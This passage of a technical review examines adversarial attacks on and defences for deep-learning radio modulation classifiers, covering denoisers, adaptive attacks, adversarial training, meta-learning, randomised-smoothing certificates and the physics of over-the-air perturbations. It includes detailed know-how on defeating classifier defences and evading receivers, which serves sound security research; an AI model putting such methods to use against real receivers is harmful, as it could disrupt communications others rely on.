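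DeepFool's results fit the same reading. The attack stops as soon as it crosses the boundary between two labels, and Liu and colleagues set it to overshoot by only 0.0001. If that boundary is the one for the classifier without the denoiser, almost any change the denoiser makes could push the signal back to the correct side.

So the attacks were probably oblivious, judging by the numbers. The paper describes no attack that differentiates through the denoiser, but it doesn't rule one out. Other causes could also have contributed. AutoAttack ran for only 10 steps, whereas Croce and Hein's standard version runs its gradient attacks for 100, and the denoiser might distort gradients in a way that hampers some attacks more than others. Checking the code would quickly show whether any attack differentiated through the denoiser.

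### An uneven comparison

With adversarial training, the classifier is the whole defence, so a standard attack on the classifier also attacks the defence. The results suggest that Liu and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained classifier directly, because five steps of DeepFool reduced its accuracy to 30.16%, and DeepFool's perturbations are so small that they rarely work on a network they weren't made for.

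If the attacks on the denoiser were oblivious, it faced a weaker attacker than adversarial training did, one who didn't know about the defence. The denoiser's lead could shrink or disappear if both defences faced the stronger attacker. The MIM results hint at this, as the relative improvement over adversarial training was as low as 4.09%, or about one percentage point.

Two of the denoiser's advantages don't depend on the attacks. It kept 70% accuracy on clean signals, compared with about 63.5% for adversarial training. It also took 1.21 hours to train on one graphics processor, while adversarial training took 14.68 hours.

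### The missing test

To attack the whole receiver, the tester needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the signal that enters the denoiser. By the chain rule, this is

D′(**x**)ᵀ **g**

where **g** is the classifier's gradient at the cleaned signal D(**x**), and D′(**x**) is a table of slopes showing how much each output of the denoiser changes with each of its inputs. An oblivious attack leaves out D′ and computes **g** at the uncleaned signal.

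The difference can decide whether an attack works. For example, a classifier might read two numbers, where raising the first by 1 lowers the correct label's lead by 1 and raising the second by 1 lowers it by 3. The denoiser passes on any change to the first number in full, but only a tenth of any change to the second. The attacker may add a perturbation of length 1.

| Attack | Perturbation | Drop in the lead after denoising |
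|---|---|---|
| Computed against the classifier | (0.32, 0.95) | 0.60 |
| Computed against the denoiser and classifier together | (0.96, 0.29) | 1.04 |

If the correct label leads by 0.8, the first attack fails and the second succeeds. An oblivious test overstates how much the denoiser helps, but the denoiser is still useful, because without it the first perturbation would lower the lead by 3.16.

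The JiT denoiser should be easy to test. It is a single pass through a six-layer network, so ordinary software can compute the combined gradient. It also uses no randomness, so the tester doesn't need EOT. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) makes the same point about its own one-step image purifier, and tests it with an attack designed for this kind of defence.

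A reasonable test would first run PGD on the combined system at the same limits, with at least 100 steps and ten random starts. If the gradients were very small or erratic, the tester could use BPDA, treating the denoiser's output as equal to its input when computing gradients. The tester should also include the original MIM perturbations and combine the results signal by signal. Finally, the tester should raise the limit until accuracy falls to chance, about 4% with 24 modulations.

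The perturbations' strength in radio terms is also unclear, because Liu and colleagues don't give a PNR or say how they scaled the signals. If the received signals have an average power of 1, limits of 0.100 and 0.200 correspond to PNRs of up to about −7 and −1 dB.

### What this test did to image purifiers

Image researchers have already faced this question with purifiers based on diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise in many small steps. The best known, DiffPure, adds random noise intended to mask the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise.

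The full gradient is hard to get here because the reverse process may run the network dozens of times, and storing every intermediate result can take more memory than a graphics processor has. The DiffPure paper therefore used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation numerically. Other papers resorted to BPDA.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed gradients directly through the purifier instead. When memory ran out, they computed the gradient through a "surrogate" with fewer denoising steps, then tested the resulting perturbation on the real defence. Their PGD attack took 200 steps and averaged over 20 random draws at each step. The figures are for CIFAR-10 and all use the same perturbation limit.

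| Purifier | Accuracy with the earlier gradient method | Accuracy with direct or surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 74.38% (adjoint) | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 75.59% (BPDA) | 24.06% |
| ADP | 66.91% (BPDA) | 33.48% |
| DISCO (not a diffusion model) | 47.18% (BPDA) | 0% |

The designers of these defences had tried to attack the purifier too in their earlier tests, but an inaccurate gradient alone was enough to inflate the results. AutoAttack also overestimated DiffPure's robustness, leaving 63.60% accuracy where PGD with averaging left 46.84%. Lee and Kim note that AutoAttack may not suit randomised defences, but that can't explain its results for the JiT denoiser, which isn't random.

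Later work has mostly confirmed the lower figures. *ADBM* (2024), which presents a rival purifier, measured 45.83% for DiffPure using exact gradients and many random draws. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that attackers can do more damage by also distorting the half-cleaned images. *NADD* (2026) repeats the warning about the adjoint method and tests its own purifier with averaged gradients.

BPDA can fail badly if it uses a poor substitute for the purifier. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a diffusion purifier kept 69% accuracy under an attack that used a separate network as the substitute. A different attack had reduced accuracy to 42.15% with perturbations half as large. BPDA should therefore be only a backup test for the JiT denoiser.

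An attack that uses direct gradients still has to run long enough to reach full strength. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers that protect AI agents reading web pages, using gradients that pass through every denoising step. Running the attack for longer, with one restart, lowered one purifier's score by another 15 percentage points and a second purifier's by only 2.5. The test covered 20 pages, so these figures are rough. When the attacker could change each pixel by half its full range, the two purifiers still scored 30% and 35%, so even this attack may not have reached full strength.

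### How much of the robustness is real

Purification can give some protection even against a strong attack. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, separated the real protection from the part that comes from randomness. When they fixed the random draws, the purifier shrank a neighbourhood of similar images to about a quarter of its width. When they let the draws vary, the randomness affected the output about 170 times as much as the differences between the images did. Averaging over draws did not fully remove the resulting gradient masking.

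They also cite another group's finding that DiffPure keeps only 16.8% accuracy when the attacker knows the random draws. This is a very strict condition, because a real attacker usually can't predict them. But a defence that uses no randomness, like the JiT denoiser, doesn't have that protection, because anyone with a copy of it can work out exactly what it will do to a signal.

The JiT denoiser's designers argue that clean signals occupy a small region of all possible signals and that the network projects an attacked signal back onto that region, near where it started. But Liu and Wei also found that diffusion purifiers moved attacked images further from the originals. The average distance grew from about 1.1 to 3.6 with random sampling like DiffPure's, and to 2.8 with a deterministic version. The JiT denoiser may behave differently, since it adds no noise and takes only one step. Measuring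 the distance between each cleaned signal and its original would show whether it does.

*FlowPure* (2025) is the closest image counterpart, because it also trains its purifier with flow matching. It did well against attackers who didn't know about the purifier. Under fully adaptive attacks, every purifier in the study, including FlowPure, suffered what the paper calls a "consistent collapse". The paper argues that researchers should pay more attention to attackers who don't know about the purifier, because real attackers rarely have full access.

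This is a fair argument for radio too, since an attacker may never see the inside of the receiver. But the JiT denoiser's robustness against attackers who don't know about it is fragile, because the method and dataset are public and training takes little more than an hour. An attacker who suspects the receiver uses a denoiser could train a substitute and attack that.

The image experiments show that a purifier can lose half its measured accuracy or more when the attack uses a better gradient, with no change to the defence or the perturbation limit. Their figures can't be used to predict how far the JiT denoiser's accuracy would fall, because photographs differ from I/Q samples and most of these purifiers add noise.

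### Removing the samples that mislead the classifier

A preprocessor can also delete suspicious parts of a signal. In *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025) use Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing credit, to decide what to delete. The Shapley value of an input is the average change in the network's output when that input is added to a random selection of the others. A negative value means the input pushes the network away from the correct modulation. Computing this exactly for 256 numbers would be infeasible, so they estimate it from gradients.

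SHAP-AFT, a defence by Dong and colleagues, starts with a detector that sends apparently clean signals straight to the classifier. For the rest, the receiver uses 330 attacked signals whose modulation it already knows. It adds up the Shapley values at each of the 128 sample positions, deletes the positions with the most negative totals, and retrains the classifier on 2,000 attacked signals with the same positions missing. Dong and colleagues report that, on RML2016.10a at the largest perturbation limit, this raised accuracy over the undefended classifier by about 25% under FGSM, 51% under BIM and 34% under PGD. Retraining without the deletions worked less well, so the Shapley values seem to help.

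However, BIM and PGD were weaker than their limits suggest. The largest limit was 0.1 per number, but BIM took 10 steps of 0.004, so it could change a number by at most 0.04. PGD took 10 steps of 0.001 from a random start of up to 0.03, so its maximum was also 0.04. As the limit rose from 0.025 to 0.1, only the random start grew, and PGD's steps could still add no more than 0.01. Dong and colleagues observe that their defence stays more stable under PGD than adversarial training does as the limit rises, but this comparison largely tests resistance to random noise.

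The defence also needs known signals that have been subjected to the same attack as the unknown ones. That's conceivable if a third party interferes with a friendly link, since the friendly transmitter can send a few test signals. But the third party could stay silent during the test signals, or use a different attack on them. The eavesdropper in the battlefield example can't use the defence, because they have no labelled signals from the enemy transmitter.

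Dong and colleagues don't describe an attack on the complete system. Such an attack would be simple to set up, because deleting fixed positions doesn't hide the gradient for the remaining ones. The attacker would compute the perturbation against the retrained classifier, put no power into the deleted positions, and include the detector in the objective. The defender could then collect new examples and retrain, so a fair test would let each side respond several times.

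### Switching from time to frequency

Other receivers change how they represent the signal without cleaning it. In *Frequency-based Automated Modulation Classification in the Presence of Adversaries*, Sahay, Brinton and Love (2020) applied a discrete Fourier transform, which converts the I/Q samples into the amount of each frequency in the signal. They trained one convolutional network on the I/Q samples and another on the frequencies, using four modulations at an SNR of 18 dB. Both networks classified about 99% of clean signals correctly.

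Sahay and colleagues then computed perturbations against the I/Q network. FGSM reduced its accuracy to 23.58% and BIM to 20.56%. On the same attacked signals, the frequency network's accuracy was still 76.81% under FGSM and 73.47% under BIM. They state that their attacker knows the I/Q network but is "blind" to the frequency one.

The Fourier transform can't remove a perturbation, because it can be reversed to recover the original samples. It is also linear, so the transform of an attacked signal is the transform of the clean signal plus that of the perturbation. Every perturbation that fools the frequency network therefore has a matching waveform that an attacker could add to the samples. The gradient also passes easily through the transform.

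*A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks*, a later paper by the same team, attacks the frequency network directly. FGSM at a PNR of 5 dB reduced one frequency network's accuracy to 31.03%, while an I/Q network of the same design kept 94.25% on those signals. Each representation is fragile under direct attack, and the protection comes from perturbations failing to transfer between them. But perturbations can transfer. On signals from the 2018 dataset, FGSM computed on an I/Q network at a PNR of 10 dB left its frequency counterpart with only 40.36% accuracy.

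The ensemble in that paper averages the outputs of several networks of both kinds. The attacker computes perturbations on a substitute, VT-CNN2. With BIM at a PNR of 8 dB, VT-CNN2's accuracy fell to 22.23%, while the ensemble's was 90.53%. An ensemble of networks of identical design, all using I/Q samples, reached only 25.94%, so variety among the networks matters against this attacker.

The paper limits its claims to black-box attacks, arguing that attackers rarely have white-box knowledge in wireless communications. Its claims therefore don't cover an attacker who knows every network in the ensemble. As with the binarised ensemble, that attacker could compute one perturbation against all the networks together, and transfer results don't measure how much accuracy would remain.

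The black-box claim could be tested with a stronger attack. VT-CNN2 used one representation at a time. An attacker who guessed that the receiver used both could train a substitute on each and compute a single perturbation to fool both substitutes, without access to the receiver.

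## Does adversarial training or a mathematical guarantee give a more lasting result?

Detectors, denoisers and ensembles add components that an attacker must get round, whereas adversarial training changes only the classifier's weights. It has a better record against adaptive attacks than the other defences that researchers can check only by experiment. Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee that no later attack can overturn, but the guarantee covers only very weak perturbations.

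### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training signals. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has done as much damage as possible to each signal:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖**r**‖ ≤ ε of J(**x** + **r**, y; θ) ]

Adversarial training is a min-max problem in which the defender chooses network weights to minimise the highest loss an attacker can cause. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a practical network, so the training program approximates it by running PGD on a training signal using the network's current weights. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed signal. The program keeps computing new perturbations because old ones lose their effect as the weights change.

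Adversarial training was one of only two defences in the 2018 case study with no sign of obfuscated gradients. It is also probably why three of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked kept a fair amount of accuracy. *SafeAMC* describes it as generally the best defence available. It holds up partly because standard attacks already target the whole defence and the designer has run one of them on the network throughout training, so an outsider's PGD attack adds little that is new. This advantage disappears if the training attack is weak, as it was for thermometer encoding.

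Adversarial training protects mainly against the type and size of perturbation used in training. Whether it also protects against unseen attack methods depends on how the network was trained, although some radio papers claim it never does. If the network is trained with PGD, and PGD finds nearly the worst perturbation within a size limit, other methods can't do much more damage within that limit, at least on the training signals. A network trained on one stored set of perturbations doesn't have this protection.

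### SafeAMC

*SafeAMC* applied the min-max method to two networks, a ResNet and a variant of VT-CNN2. It measures a perturbation by the signal-to-perturbation ratio, so 20 dB means that the perturbation has 1% of the signal's power. Training used PGD with seven steps, each 0.36 times the perturbation limit, and testing used 20 steps of 0.125 times the limit. In both attacks the steps could add up to about two and a half times the limit, so they weren't too short to reach it. The test attack had full access to the trained network.

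The table gives accuracy on RadioML 2018.01A. Accuracy is low even without an attack because many of the test signals are much weaker than the noise.

| Network | Training attack | No attack | 25 dB | 20 dB | 15 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VT-CNN2 variant | None | 45.2% | 9.9% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| VT-CNN2 variant | 20 dB | 37.2% | 29.2% | 25.1% | 13.7% |
| VT-CNN2 variant | 15 dB | 32.4% | 30.4% | 27.8% | 21.4% |
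| ResNet | None | 60.8% | 24.6% | 17.7% | 10.6% |
| ResNet | 20 dB | 36.1% | 34.2% | 32.5% | 28.6% |
| ResNet | 15 dB | 31.2% | 30.5% | 30.0% | 28.1% |

Adversarial training at 20 dB raised the ResNet's accuracy by about 15 percentage points under a 20 dB attack but lowered it by about 25 points on clean signals. The training would therefore improve the ResNet's overall accuracy only if an attacker perturbed more than about 63% of signals. For the smaller network, the break-even point is about 29%.

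The VT-CNN2 rows also show that the protection depends on the size of the perturbation. The network trained at 20 dB lost almost half its remaining accuracy when the attack strengthened to 15 dB. Training with stronger perturbations helped VT-CNN2 but not the ResNet, which did slightly worse at every level. The tests used only one attack method, so restarts or AutoAttack might lower the accuracies under attack.

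Some of the lost accuracy may be impossible to recover. *SafeAMC* argues that a 20 dB perturbation, which has 1% of the signal's power, can turn QAM16 into QAM64 or the reverse, in which case no classifier could do better than guess between them. Moving every QAM64 point onto the nearest point of a QAM16 grid would take about 5% of the signal's power, so a 1% perturbation makes only part of that change, though this may be enough in a noisy signal.

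*SafeAMC* also gives some evidence that adversarial training improves what the network learns. On simulated signals, perturbations designed to make the ordinary network classify signals as BPSK moved the symbols in seemingly random directions. With the adversarially trained network, they moved the symbols towards the two points that BPSK uses. An ideal statistical classifier also relies on the distances between symbols and a modulation's points, so an attacker has to change the signal in a more meaningful way to fool the adversarially trained network.

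### Meta-learning and "unseen" attacks

In two papers, researchers at Clemson University tried to prepare a network for new attacks with meta-learning, which trains it to adapt quickly. In *Adaptive Meta-learning-based Adversarial Training for Robust Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025), Bamdad, Owfi and Afghah combined 11 network designs with five attack methods: FGSM, PGD, MIM, Carlini-Wagner, and the fixed perturbation of Sadeghi and Larsson. For each of the 55 pairs, they computed perturbations against a substitute network and added them to the RML2016.10a dataset. They trained on 50 of the resulting datasets and kept five for testing.

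In MAML, one of the three meta-learning algorithms they tried, the program copies the network's weights and adjusts the copy on a few signals from one dataset:

θ′ = θ − α∇J₁(θ)

Here J₁ is the loss on those signals and α the step size. The program then measures the copy's loss, J₂, on other signals from the same dataset and changes the original weights to reduce it:

θ ← θ − β∇J₂(θ′)

where β is a second step size. After many rounds with different datasets, the network has starting weights that need only a little further training to cope with a new attack.

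To reach the same accuracy, the meta-trained networks needed two labelled examples per modulation from the new attack, a network adversarially trained on one attack needed 30, and a network trained on clean signals needed 60. Adapting took about 0.4 seconds. With no examples, the meta-trained networks did better than the other two did with ten.

Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues also changed the signals between training and testing in *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (November 2025). They trained on RML2016.10a and tested on RadioML 2018.01A, using seven modulations that both contain. To adapt, the receiver uses many unlabelled signals from the new environment and five or ten labelled ones per modulation. They train a small extra network to identify which dataset a signal came from, using the classifier's internal features, and train the classifier to produce features that make this difficult.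 What the classifier learned from the old data should then carry over to the new data. The table converts the paper's error rates into accuracy on attacked signals.

| Training before deployment | No adaptation | Adapted, 5 labelled examples | Adapted, 10 labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 18.8% | 22.9% |
| Clean signals | 20.4% | 37.6% | 43.9% |
| Adversarial training | 34.0% | 44.2% | 48.0% |
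| Meta-learning | 46.4% | 53.5% | 60.9% |

Both papers describe the test attacks as unseen, but each attack method appears in 11 of the 55 pairs, so holding out five pairs can't remove any method from training. It can remove at most one network design. An unseen attack in the January paper is therefore a new combination of mostly familiar parts. The November test is harder because the substitutes learned from the second dataset, but it uses the same five attack methods.

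None of the test attacks targeted the defended network. Owfi and colleagues argue that an attacker will rarely have access to it, and they claim robustness only to black-box attacks. An adaptive test would be easy to run because the meta-trained classifier is an ordinary network. The tester would let the classifier adapt and then run PGD on its new weights.

The comparison with adversarial training also has a weakness, because Owfi and colleagues took the training perturbations from substitute models, whereas *SafeAMC* recomputed them against the network being trained. Meta-learning therefore beat a network that had not been trained on attacks computed against its own weights. Its lead might be smaller, or disappear, against a network that had.

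### A guarantee from random noise

Certified methods rely on a proof rather than on the failure of attacks tried against them. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review for signal-processing engineers, cites the record of defences without guarantees as the reason for wanting one.

In randomised smoothing, the receiver adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the signal and classifies the result. It does this many times with fresh noise and reports the most common label. If that label has probability pA and the runner-up has probability pB, no perturbation shorter than R can change the reported label, where

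R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because a normally distributed value has a 90% chance of being less than 1.28 standard deviations above the average.

In the proof, the noisy copies of a signal form a cloud, and a perturbation of length r shifts the whole cloud by r. If the shift is short, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so no label's share of the cloud can change much. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives the exact limits, which hold for any network design. At worst, the leading label's probability falls from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ), and the runner-up's rises from pB to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). Starting from 90% and 10%, a shift of one σ gives 61% and 39%, so the label stays the same. At 1.28σ both reach 50%, and the guarantee ends. The proof doesn't use the network's gradients,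 so gradient masking can't affect it.

This kind of guarantee suits radio. The square of a perturbation's length is its energy, so the guarantee covers every perturbation that reaches the receiver's input with energy below R². It holds whether the attacker used FGSM or a method not yet invented, and however the channel distorted the perturbation.

### How weak the covered perturbations are

A typical classifier input has 256 numbers, so the smoothing noise has an average energy of 256σ². With pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 1.28σ, and the strongest perturbation the guarantee covers has an energy of 1.64σ², which is 0.64% of the noise energy, or about 22 dB below it. With pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the strongest perturbation covered is about 17 dB below the noise.

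The receiver can't compute pA exactly, so it uses a lower bound estimated from its sample of noisy copies. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.9993. This caps R at 3.20σ, about 14 dB below the noise. Using 100,000 copies would raise the cap by only 1.5 dB.

Covering a stronger perturbation requires more noise, which makes the signal harder to classify. In the earlier example, the SNR is 10 dB and the PNR is −10 dB. The last column of the table gives the SNR that remains after the receiver adds enough noise to cover the perturbation.

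| pA | R | Covered energy, relative to the smoothing noise | SNR left for the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.28σ | −22 dB | −2.2 dB |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | −17 dB | 2.4 dB |
| 0.9993 | 3.20σ | −14 dB | 4.6 dB |

Even in the best case, the receiver loses more than 5 dB of SNR to cover a perturbation ten times weaker than the existing noise. At a PNR of 0 dB, the best case would leave an SNR of about −4 dB, and the classifier would still have to give the same answer for all 10,000 copies.

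### Smoothing applied to modulation classifiers

*Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) is mainly about attacks that allow for the radio channel, but it also uses smoothing in two ways. The first was to train VT-CNN2 on noisy copies of its training signals. At an SNR of 10 dB, noise with σ of 0.001 or 0.005 made the network more accurate than the original at every PNR tested, while much stronger noise made it worse. This result is experimental and carries no guarantee.

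Kim and colleagues then classified 20 noisy copies of each attacked signal. For one QAM64 signal, 14 copies got the correct label and six got QAM16. If the two labels were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen 11.5% of the time. This was above the 5% they allowed, so the receiver gave no answer. For another attacked QAM64 signal, all 20 copies got the correct label, and they call this defence certified with 95% confidence.

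Their test establishes which label is most common but doesn't produce a radius. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) describes two standard procedures, one that returns a label or abstains and one that returns a label with a radius. If all 20 copies agreed, the second would certify a radius of about 1.08σ at 95% confidence, which is only 0.0011 at σ = 0.001.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Randomized Smoothing*, used 10,000 noisy copies of each signal and added a filter that removes high frequencies. Clean signals in RML2016.10a have most of their energy at low frequencies, while the energy of FGSM and PGD perturbations is more spread out. The filter and noise together raised accuracy by an average of 19.37% under FGSM and 18.21% under PGD. But the filter also removed almost 90% of the energy of clean AM-SSB signals. An attacker who knew about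 the filter could also put the whole perturbation at frequencies it lets through, which might shrink the improvement.

The certificate would still hold against that attacker if the receiver added the noise before filtering each copy, because the filter would then count as part of the classifier and the formula for R would stay the same. But with a noise standard deviation of σ = 0.001, R can't exceed 0.0032. The attacks in Zhang, Zhong and colleagues' main comparison start at a limit of 0.005, so the guarantee doesn't cover any of them. The researchers also describe their certified accuracy curves inconsistently, ranking ordinary smoothing first in their discussion but the filtered version first in their conclusion.

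### What the guarantee leaves out

The certificate holds only while the attack energy reaching the receiver stays within R, and the receiver can't control how much energy arrives. An attacker can always exceed R by transmitting at higher power or moving closer.

The guarantee also applies only at the point where the receiver adds the noise, and a radius can be misleading without the signal level at that point. In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) certified the same median radius, 0.008, on two collections of recordings. The permitted perturbation was 84 dB below the signal in one and 91 dB below it in the other, because the recordings had different energies. Signal levels also change when a radio receiver adjusts its gain. Doubling the gain doubles the amplitude of the interference before the receiver adds its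 noise, so a fixed radius covers only a quarter as much interference power at the antenna.

Any processing applied after the noise is part of the certified system. When Park and colleagues clipped noisy recordings of spoken keywords to a fixed range, certified accuracy fell from 92% to 80%, but the certificates were still valid for the system with clipping. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) has a similar step for wifi measurements, setting negative values to zero after adding the noise. An engineer who later changes a step like this has a different classifier and needs to certify it again.

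A classifier that called every signal QPSK would always have the largest possible radius, even when its answer was wrong. Certified accuracy is therefore a better measure than the radius alone. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) counts an input towards certified accuracy only if the answer is correct and the radius is at least the stated size, so wrong answers and abstentions both count as failures.

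Certification also takes a lot of computing time. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify 50,000 ImageNet pictures, with up to 100,000 copies of each, at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Radio classifiers are smaller, but at the speed reported for AiTViT, processing 10,000 copies of a signal that lasts 128 microseconds would still take about two seconds. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the radius instead, and uses conformal calibration to make the predictions reliable with high probability. This calibration may fail under attack for the same reason as Conformal Shield's guarantee.

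Another way to avoid the copies is to build a network with a proven limit on how much it can amplify a change in its input. *Lipschitz Thinking* reviews this approach. If a perturbation of length r can change each score by at most L · r, and the highest score leads by m, then no perturbation shorter than m/(2L) can change the label. The receiver can find m by running the network once. But L has to be a proven maximum, so an estimate found by searching, like the one by Sadhukhan and colleagues for RBLResNet, wouldn't guarantee this.

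## What changes when a perturbation must be transmitted by radio?

When a tester adds a perturbation to a stored signal, the classifier receives exactly the numbers that the attack computed. A radio attacker controls only what leaves its own antenna. The receiver records

**x**_adv = h_s **s** + h_a **δ** + **n**

where **s** is the transmitted signal, **δ** the transmitted perturbation and **n** the noise. The channels h_s and h_a describe how the signal and the perturbation change on their way to the receiver. In the simplest case each is a single complex number, whose size gives the change in amplitude and whose angle gives the change in phase. The perturbation **r** of a file test corresponds to h_a **δ**, so the attacker chooses **δ**, but **r** also depends on the path and the hardware.

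If the transmitter adds the perturbation to its own signal, both travel through the same channel. A separate attacker's perturbation travels through a different channel. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* that earlier attacks on modulation classifiers had left out the attacker's channel. Despite the paper's title, its results come from simulation.

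### Distance and fading

In free space, a signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so an attacker twice as far away needs four times the power (6 dB more) to deliver the same perturbation. Power usually falls faster among buildings. Engineers describe the rate with a path-loss exponent γ, where received power is proportional to 1/distance^γ and γ is 2 in free space. Kim and colleagues chose γ = 2.7 to represent a city, and at that value an attacker twice as far away needs 6.5 times the power.

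*Channel Aware Adversarial Attacks are Not Robust*, by Sinha and Soysal, calculates the transmit power an attacker needs for a PNR of 0 dB at the receiver. It then considers an attacker who knows how the channel varies in general but has to guess the distance. This attacker guesses 10 units, so it always transmits at 4 dB. The last column of the table follows from the difference between the two powers.

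| Actual distance | Transmit power needed | PNR at the receiver if the attacker assumes 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −24 dB | 28 dB |
| 4 | −7 dB | 11 dB |
| 10 | 4 dB | 0 dB |
| 64 | 26 dB | −22 dB |
| 100 | 30 dB | −26 dB |

An attacker who is further away than they think has almost no effect. One who is closer than they think succeeds, but with interference strong enough to be easy to detect. Misjudging the path-loss exponent causes the same problem. At a distance of 10, an attacker needs 11 dB more power if the exponent is 3.8 instead of 2.7. Sinha and Soysal conclude that such attacks are likely to fail without a precise estimate of the distance. This applies to attackers who want to stay hidden near the noise level, since those who don't mind being noticed can transmit more power.

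Fading adds variation that the attacker can't predict from distance. Radio waves reach the receiver by several routes and reinforce or cancel each other depending on their phases. In the Rayleigh model, which both teams used, the received power is below a tenth of its average about 10% of the time. A perturbation planned for the average would then be at least 10 dB too weak. But the wanted signal fades too, and when h_s drops and h_a doesn't, the perturbation is stronger relative to the signal than the attacker planned.

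### Phase, timing and frequency

A perturbation can reach the receiver at full strength and still have no effect if its phase is wrong. Suppose the attacker builds it along the loss gradient and the channel rotates the phase of every sample by an angle φ. For a small perturbation, the rise in the loss is multiplied by cos φ. At 60° the rise is halved, at 90° it is zero, and at 180° the perturbation lowers the loss, which helps the classifier. At a carrier frequency of 2.4 GHz the wavelength is 12.5 cm, so an error of about 2 cm in the path length rotates the phase by 60° and an error of about 6 cm reverses it.

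Frequency errors make the phase drift during the signal. Every radio generates its carrier with its own oscillator, and no two agree exactly. For a mismatch of f hertz, the phase turns over N samples by

360° · f · N / (sampling rate)

At a million samples a second, a frequency mismatch of 100 Hz makes the phase drift by 4.6° over 128 samples and 37° over 1,024. That mismatch is only 0.04 parts per million of a 2.4 GHz carrier. At 1,000 Hz, the phase drifts by 46° over 128 samples and completes a full turn over 1,024.

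*Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, by Flowers, Buehrer and Headley, simulated frequency and timing errors. The smallest frequency offset they tested, 0.1% of the sampling rate (1,000 Hz at a rate of 1 MHz), raised the classifier's accuracy under FGSM by about 10 percentage points. The classifier had trained on offsets up to ten times as large, so it handled such offsets well when there was no attack.

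The timing test used perturbations computed for consecutive blocks of 128 samples, but the classifier started its blocks a few samples later. With a perturbation 12 dB below the signal, a delay of four samples, or half a symbol, could raise accuracy by 20 points. Delays longer than one symbol made little further difference.

In these tests, the signal and perturbation still shifted together. An attacker using a separate device has a harder task because its perturbation also shifts in time and rotates in phase relative to the signal.

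Flowers, Buehrer and Headley suggest that a receiver could exploit this by classifying several versions of each signal, with slightly different timing and frequency, and comparing the labels. An attacker who expects this can use EOT, with channel effects as the random changes:

maximise, over ‖**δ**‖² ≤ P, the average of J(h_s **s** + T(**δ**) + **n**, y)

Here P is the attacker's energy limit and T applies a random delay, phase, frequency offset and fading. If the receiver also shifts the whole signal, the attacker includes those shifts in the average.

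A tester can easily make a mistake when averaging gradients over a completely unknown phase. At **δ** = 0, the gradient for each phase cancels the gradient for the opposite phase, so the average is zero. An attack that starts from the unperturbed signal, as BIM does, then has only sampling error to follow. A random start avoids this problem, but the perturbation will still need more power than one computed for a known phase.

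### Inside the radios

Flowers, Buehrer and Headley also list three hardware obstacles, without measuring them: filters, amplifiers and converters.

A receiver filters out frequencies that the wanted signal doesn't use. With the settings in the simulation, the digital signals take up about 17% of the sampled bandwidth. If a perturbation spread its energy evenly over the whole band, a filter that passed only the signal's part would remove about 83% of it. FGSM perturbations have abrupt jumps, so some of their energy probably lies outside the signal's band. But a filter is linear and its gradient is easy to compute, so an attacker who includes it in the attack will put the energy where the filter lets it through.

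Power amplifiers flatten high peaks. When a transmitter sends the signal and perturbation through one amplifier, the distortion depends on their sum, so the amplifier changes the perturbation before it reaches the air. An attacker sending a weak perturbation from a separate transmitter can keep that transmitter's amplifier in its nearly linear range.

The receiver then adjusts its gain to make the incoming signal fit its analogue-to-digital converter, which rounds each value to one of a fixed number of levels. An 8-bit converter has 256 levels, so a signal that fills its range has an amplitude of 128. A perturbation with 1% of the signal's power has a tenth of that amplitude, or about 13 levels, and rounding hardly affects it. If a strong transmission on a nearby frequency makes the receiver turn the gain down by 20 dB, the perturbation's amplitude falls to little more than one level, and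 rounding distorts it badly. The wanted signal's amplitude also falls, to about 13 levels, so the classifier may do worse as well.

### Three places to attack from

Flowers, Buehrer and Headley described three attack positions and simulated two of them with FGSM. In one, the attacker has direct access to the classifier's input. In the other, called "self protect", a transmitter hides its own signal from an eavesdropper. They left the third, the "cover" attack, for later work. In that attack, a separate device could protect several small transmitters that can't spare the power to protect themselves.

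With direct access, a perturbation 10 dB below the signal reduced accuracy on RML2016.10a to below chance. Random noise needed 8 dB more power to have the same effect. The same network was also trained on inputs of 128, 256 and 512 samples. Longer inputs gave higher accuracy when the perturbation was extremely weak, but lower accuracy once it exceeded about 3% of the signal's power. This ranking might change when the perturbation is transmitted by radio, because a frequency mismatch has more time to rotate the phase over a longer input.

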